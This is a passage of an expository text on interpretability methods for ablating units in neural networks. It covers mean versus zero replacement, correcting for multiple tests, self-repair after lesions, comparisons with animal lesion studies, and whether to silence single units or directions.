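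Suppose a unit's value is 0.85 for plural subjects and 0.75 for singular ones. The readout multiplies this value by 4 and subtracts 3.2, a constant that training has adapted to a unit that stays near 0.8. The rest of the network adds 1 to the result for plural subjects and subtracts 1 for singular ones. The network produces a plural verb if the total is positive and a singular verb if it is negative.

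| Replacement | Score, plural subject | Score, singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Mean (0.8) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Resampled (0.75 or 0.85) | 0.8 or 1.2 | −1.2 or −0.8 |
| Zero | −2.2 | −4.2 |

Setting the unit to its mean removes the 0.2 that its variation contributed, and the network still gets every verb right. Setting it to zero makes every verb singular. An experimenter who tried only zero would see plural agreement fail and singular agreement survive, and might call this a plural unit, although it contributes little to either. The disturbance also spreads through recurrence. If the unit feeds another unit with a weight of 1.5, zeroing it lowers that unit's input by about 1.2 at every step, while setting it to its mean changes the input by at most 0.075.

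For a readout that is a weighted sum, a short calculation gives the size of the direct effect. If the unit has weight w, average μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the score is

- zero: w²(μ² + σ²)
- mean: w²σ²
- resampled: 2w²σ²

In the example, these come to 10.28, 0.04 and 0.08. Resampling does twice as much damage as using the mean because it removes the variation due to the first input and adds that of a second. If L is also the squared error, the mean is the optimal constant.

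Setting a unit to its mean can be a poor choice in a more complex network. If a unit is at 0 on nine inputs out of ten and at 1 on the tenth, its mean is 0.1, a value it never takes. A network that reacts to any value above 0 would then respond to every input as if it were a weak version of the rare one.

A recurrent unit also has a value at every time step, so the experimenter has to choose between replacing its activity with one average for the whole run and using a separate average for each step. A single average removes both the unit's usual pattern over time and its response to the input, while separate averages preserve the usual pattern. In Hawes and Nolan's navigation network, many units ramp up or down along the track, so averaging separately at each position would leave the ramps almost intact and test only the small departures from them.

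### How much the choice matters in practice

Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small, a transformer, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They replaced attention heads and whole blocks of neurons one at a time. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as the mean. Since the optimal constant carries no information about the input either, Li and Janson attribute all the excess damage to spoofing. On that reading, about eight-ninths of the typical damage from zeroing did not come from lost information.

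The optimal constant gives the lowest figure by definition, so a low figure alone doesn't show that the method measures the right thing. As a separate check, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information but keeps the rest of the sentence. The resulting ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal constants, about 0.83 with the rankings from the mean and from resampling, and only 0.590 with the ranking from zero. Zeroing can therefore change which components look important, as well as how important they look.

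The problem may be smaller for single units than these figures indicate. A head or block has many output values, which the search for an optimal constant can adjust together, whereas a single recurrent unit has only one.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found much less difference between setting neurons to zero and setting them to their mean. They replaced the values of random halves of the attention neurons in three language models and an image classifier, and also tried each neuron's most common value, which they call its peak. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

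| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Resampled from random characters or pixels | 25.97 | 27.01 | 18.57 | 39.29 |

Most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so replacing a value with zero is nearly the same as replacing it with the neuron's mean. In a minority, the values peak away from zero or have two peaks. The hidden values of an LSTM can also centre on zero, but a ReLU unit that is ever active has a positive mean, so setting it to zero always puts it below its mean.

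Resampling did far worse here than in the calculation above, probably because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from meaningless input. Taking them from other ordinary sentences, as Li and Janson did, keeps them closer to what the network normally receives. Pochinkov and colleagues also replaced thousands of neurons at once, so their experiment doesn't show how much the choice of replacement matters for a single neuron.

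### Replacements as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They studied four transformers that judge whether a statement is true, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. If a neuron has the value a(x) on a statement and a(x′) on its partner, then replacing the neuron's value with v gives a dose of

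λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ, with m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, where it is evidence for neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron is at 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so that its neutral value is 2. Setting it to zero puts it 2 below neutral, which removes the signal and also pushes the network hard towards "false". That works against the correct answer on true statements and strengthens it on false ones. The mean may not be neutral either. If 80 per cent of the test statements are true, the neuron's mean is 2.6, and setting it to that value pushes the network slightly towards "true". Lu and colleagues raised the same difficulty about units 776 and 988, whose apparent division into plural and singular may depend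 on treating zero as neutral.

The scale requires a pair of inputs that differ only in the feature under study. The sentence templates for grammatical agreement provide such pairs, but pairs for a foraging agent's route would be much harder to find.

### What to compare a lesion with

Even a well-chosen replacement disturbs the network a little, so the damage from lesioning one unit is more informative when compared with the damage from lesioning others. Animal researchers face the same problem with surgery. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) destroyed the primary visual cortex of mice, and the mice became worse at detecting faint patterns. To check whether the operation itself was the cause, they destroyed in other mice part of the cortex that handles touch, and vision suffered far less.

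Random units serve the same purpose in artificial networks, as in the 1,000 random lesions of the agreement study. But a random unit may be a weak comparison. If the candidate unit has an activation of 0.8 and an output weight of 2, zeroing it changes the score directly by 1.6, while zeroing a unit with an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 1 changes it by 0.1. Zeroing the candidate would do more damage even if its signal were irrelevant to the task.

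Comparing units with similar activity, as Hawes and Nolan did, removes part of this difference. Matching units by output weight removes another part, but matching on both can remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the readout is a weighted sum, two units with the same output weights and the same value at every step have the same direct effect on it. Any difference between their lesions must then come from what they pass on to other units, so the comparison can't test the direct effect.

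### Screening hundreds of units

A researcher who tests every unit will find some that look important by chance. A frozen network gives the same result every time it runs the same inputs, so chance enters mainly through the choice of inputs. If no unit in a network of 1,300 mattered, testing each one at a 5 per cent threshold would still pick out 65 on average.

The best-known warning about this error is a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the error in an untrained transformer with random weights. Some patterns in the network's activity correlated with the sentiment of film reviews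 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,300 units, 0.05 becomes about 0.00004. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss units with modest effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The usual procedure ranks the n p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

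p(k) ≤ k·q/n

The correction accepts that unit and all those ranked above it. With q at 0.05, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted units should be false positives on average. Ahmad and colleagues used this correction when they tested how 81 later components responded to changes in the neurons that carry the true-or-false signal. They accepted 68, about three of which might be false positives.

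Suppose a researcher silences 1,300 units one at a time, and each lesion changes the answer on 4 per cent of 600 test sentences, as often for the better as for the worse. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then about 0.8 points. If the results for different units were independent, the largest drop would be about 2.7 points by chance alone. The drops of more than 30 points for units 776 and 988 are far larger, but a researcher who singled out a unit for a drop of 3 points would need to test it again on new sentences.

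Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove every false finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a network with random weights. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on such a network as well. When units are lesioned in turn, this comparison works better with a measure such as the size of the change in the output than with accuracy, because an untrained network's accuracy is already at chance.

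### When other parts make up for the loss

A fair comparison can still underestimate a unit's contribution if the rest of the network compensates for its loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this effect in a transformer with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its values with those from other prompts. When they removed layer 18 in one example, layer 20 raised the score of the model's favoured word more than before. Other layers that normally lower this score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

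Some training methods silence random units, which would encourage backups, but this model had no such training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor a network that can work without them.

They removed entire layers, so their result doesn't show that losing one unit would cause the same response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies smaller parts, tracing which neurons in the last layer respond when one attention head is removed. In one model, the 1,000 neurons that changed most accounted for about half of the total change, and in each case examined roughly 60 per cent of the layer's neurons hardly changed. In most of the models, the neurons that compensated most for the loss had been suppressing the answer before the head was removed.

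This last finding allows two explanations of the recovery. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the score of the right answer, but silencing it lowers the score by only 3. A backup component that was inactive before the lesion may have added 7. In that case, the unit was responsible for the full 10 in the intact network, and the lesion badly understates its contribution. Alternatively, another component may have been subtracting 7 in proportion to the unit's signal, and stopped when the signal disappeared. The two components together then contributed only 3 in the intact network, which the lesion measures correctly.

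Ahmad and colleagues argue for counterweights. They varied the signal of the core neurons in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer. An idle backup should stay at its resting level until the signal drops far enough, and then switch on. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here λ is the dose applied to the core neurons, "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was within 9 per cent of the component's range. Of the 68 components with a reliable slope, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core neurons' signal.

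The case is good for these components, but Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the selection may have missed backups that act in some other way. They also accept that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. McGrath and colleagues also found approximately linear responses, but they distinguish layers that take over from layers that relax, and a network could easily contain both kinds.

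Transformers also rescale the sum of their components' outputs before the readout, so removing one component increases the effect of the others on the output. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to this rescaling. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM described earlier have no such step.

### Compensation over time steps

In a transformer, later layers respond within a single pass. A recurrent network has the opportunity to respond again at every step. In an invented example, unit a supplies 1 to the output, and unit b corrects any shortfall by half at each step:

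y(t) = a + b(t)

b(t) = b(t−1) + 0.5·(1 − y(t−1))

While a is working, the output is 1 and b stays at 0. If the experimenter silences a from step 1 on, the output follows this course:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 |

The damage almost disappears even though the weights stay fixed. An experimenter would conclude that the output depends entirely on a if they measured only at step 1, but that a hardly matters if they measured only at step 5. By contrast, the relay described earlier shows no damage at first and permanent damage later.

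Trained recurrent networks can correct some disturbances, as the navigation network did with a false speed signal. But that disturbance came through the input and left every unit working. The network might not make up for a missing unit, because that unit may help make the correction.

### Sudden and lasting silencing in animals

In animals, the effect of silencing can also depend on when the researcher measures it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that had permanently lost their motor cortex could still do this when tested some days later. Yet when the researchers used a drug to silence part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance fell sharply within hours. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later the rat performed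 as well as before.

They found the same conflict in zebra finches. Birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days after losing a brain area called Nif, but birds with a drug injected into Nif produced something like a young bird's babbling. The drug might have leaked into HVC, a neighbouring area that controls song, so they injected the same dose above Nif and closer to HVC, and the song did not change.

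Recordings from HVC, which Nif normally excites, suggested an explanation. When the researchers destroyed most of Nif on one side of the brain in four birds, activity in HVC dropped at once and some of the birds' songs broke down, but both recovered over the following days. HVC apparently holds the song's timing and needs Nif only for its usual level of excitation. In the terms introduced earlier, Nif would then be permissive and not instructive for an adult bird's song.

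Otchy and colleagues reproduced the recovery in a simulated chain of neurons, each of which sets off the next. Removing the input from Nif left many neurons below their firing threshold, and the sequence slowed or stopped early. They then let each neuron adjust its threshold until its usual activity returned, and the sequence ran to the end again.

A frozen recurrent network can't recover in this way, because its constants and weights do not change. Every lesion therefore resembles the sudden silencing of Nif, however long it lasts. A unit that supplies only steady background excitation may look as important as one that carries the answer, as unit g did in the earlier example. Setting such a unit to its mean avoids this problem. Retraining the network without the unit would be closer to a permanent lesion, but it would test only whether the network can do without the unit, as with the sentiment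 classifiers.

Performance can recover after a part is lost even if that part normally contributes to it. Quintana and colleagues showed this by silencing the visual cortex of 13 mice with light. When they silenced it on a third of the trials, the mice became much worse at detecting faint patterns. They then kept the light on throughout each session for six days, and on the first day the mice did about as well as they had without the light. When they returned to silencing the cortex on a third of the trials, the impairment came back.

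Brief silencing still mattered after the recovery, which it should not have done if a later area had adjusted to the missing input. The mice also did not begin each session badly and then improve, as they would have if the adjustment had worn off overnight. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex but can switch to other areas when it is persistently silenced. However, the light reduced the cortex's activity by only about 76 per cent, so the remaining activity may have contributed to the recovery.

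Other animal experiments support the same caution. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, an animal that permanently loses either of two areas that direct its gaze has only temporary trouble moving its eyes, but losing both causes lasting trouble. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that finches need for singing. The song was badly disturbed for about two months and then returned, even though the circuit's activity had only partly recovered. Since the birds needed this circuit, recovery after months can't show that a circuit is dispensable.

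An immediate effect therefore shows that the system, as currently set up, depends on the silenced part in some way, but it doesn't show what that part supplies. In Reardon (2015), *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, similarly says that any one kind of manipulation may reveal only some of what is happening because the brain works on several timescales.

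### Units or directions

All these refinements assume that it makes sense to silence a single unit, which many researchers doubt. A network may represent a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states, meaning a particular combination of many units' values, and any one unit may take part in several features. Features don't match single units in such cases, as noted by He and colleagues, who count the choice of a suitable element among the field's open problems. McGrath and colleagues lesioned whole layers partly because nobody had settled this question.

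If a feature has strength f and is spread evenly over n units, each unit holds f/√n, and a readout that looks along the feature's direction recovers

f/√n · 1/√n, summed over the n units, which is f

If n units carry equal shares of a feature f, zeroing one unit removes only f/n, or 1 per cent of the feature when there are 100 units. It also removes a little of every other feature that the unit helps to carry. The experimenter would see a small, unspecific loss and might conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

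The objection would be decisive for a purely linear network, where a researcher could rotate the hidden state, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs from different units. The recurrent networks described here apply tanh, ReLU or a gate to each unit separately, so rotating the hidden state would generally change what they compute. Training can therefore give single units a role of their own, though it may not.

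In several networks, performance evidently depends heavily on one or two units. Silencing unit 776 or 988 ruined agreement in some sentences. Ahmad and colleagues tested both single neurons and directions in their transformers. They found that one neuron in one model and two in each of the other three carried most of the true-or-false signal. Giving these neurons the values for the opposite answer lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 52.7 to 56.6 per cent.

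That figure can overstate the neurons' contribution, because the swap inserts the opposite signal as well as removing the original. If the response is linear, setting the neurons to the neutral midpoint would lower the preference by about half as much, or a little over a quarter. That would still be a large share for one or two neurons, but most of the preference would come from other parts of the network.

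The strongest reply to the objection is that testing directions creates problems that testing single units avoids. A researcher can test every unit in a network but not every direction, because there are infinitely many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the chance of a spurious explanation grows with the number of possible explanations. The paper also cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that changing activity along a direction can activate a pathway the network wasn't using.

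This can happen in a network with two units, p and q. Unit p is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but does not affect the output. Unit q is always 0, so the output, y = 2q, is also always 0. On an input where p is −1, the experimenter takes the direction in which p and q increase equally and sets the activity along it to its value when p is 1. This changes both units by the same amount. If it adds 1 to each, p rises to 0 and q rises to 1.

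It is exactly that large here, because the direction's value goes from −1/√2 to 1/√2. The output becomes 2, and the experimenter might conclude that the network uses the feature in p.

Resampling the units one at a time would have avoided this mistake. Giving p its value from another input leaves the output at 0, and q has the same value on every input, so resampling it changes nothing. The single-unit test therefore correctly shows that the network doesn't use the feature, whereas the test on the direction produces an effect by moving q to a value it never takes.

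This reply doesn't defend single-unit lesions when a feature is spread across many units. In the navigation network, clamping the sixth principal component nearly abolished performance on uncued trials, and a sweep of single units could easily have missed the combination responsible. A clear effect from setting one unit to ordinary values is good evidence that the network depends on that unit. If a sweep finds no such unit, the feature may be unused or it may be spread across many units.
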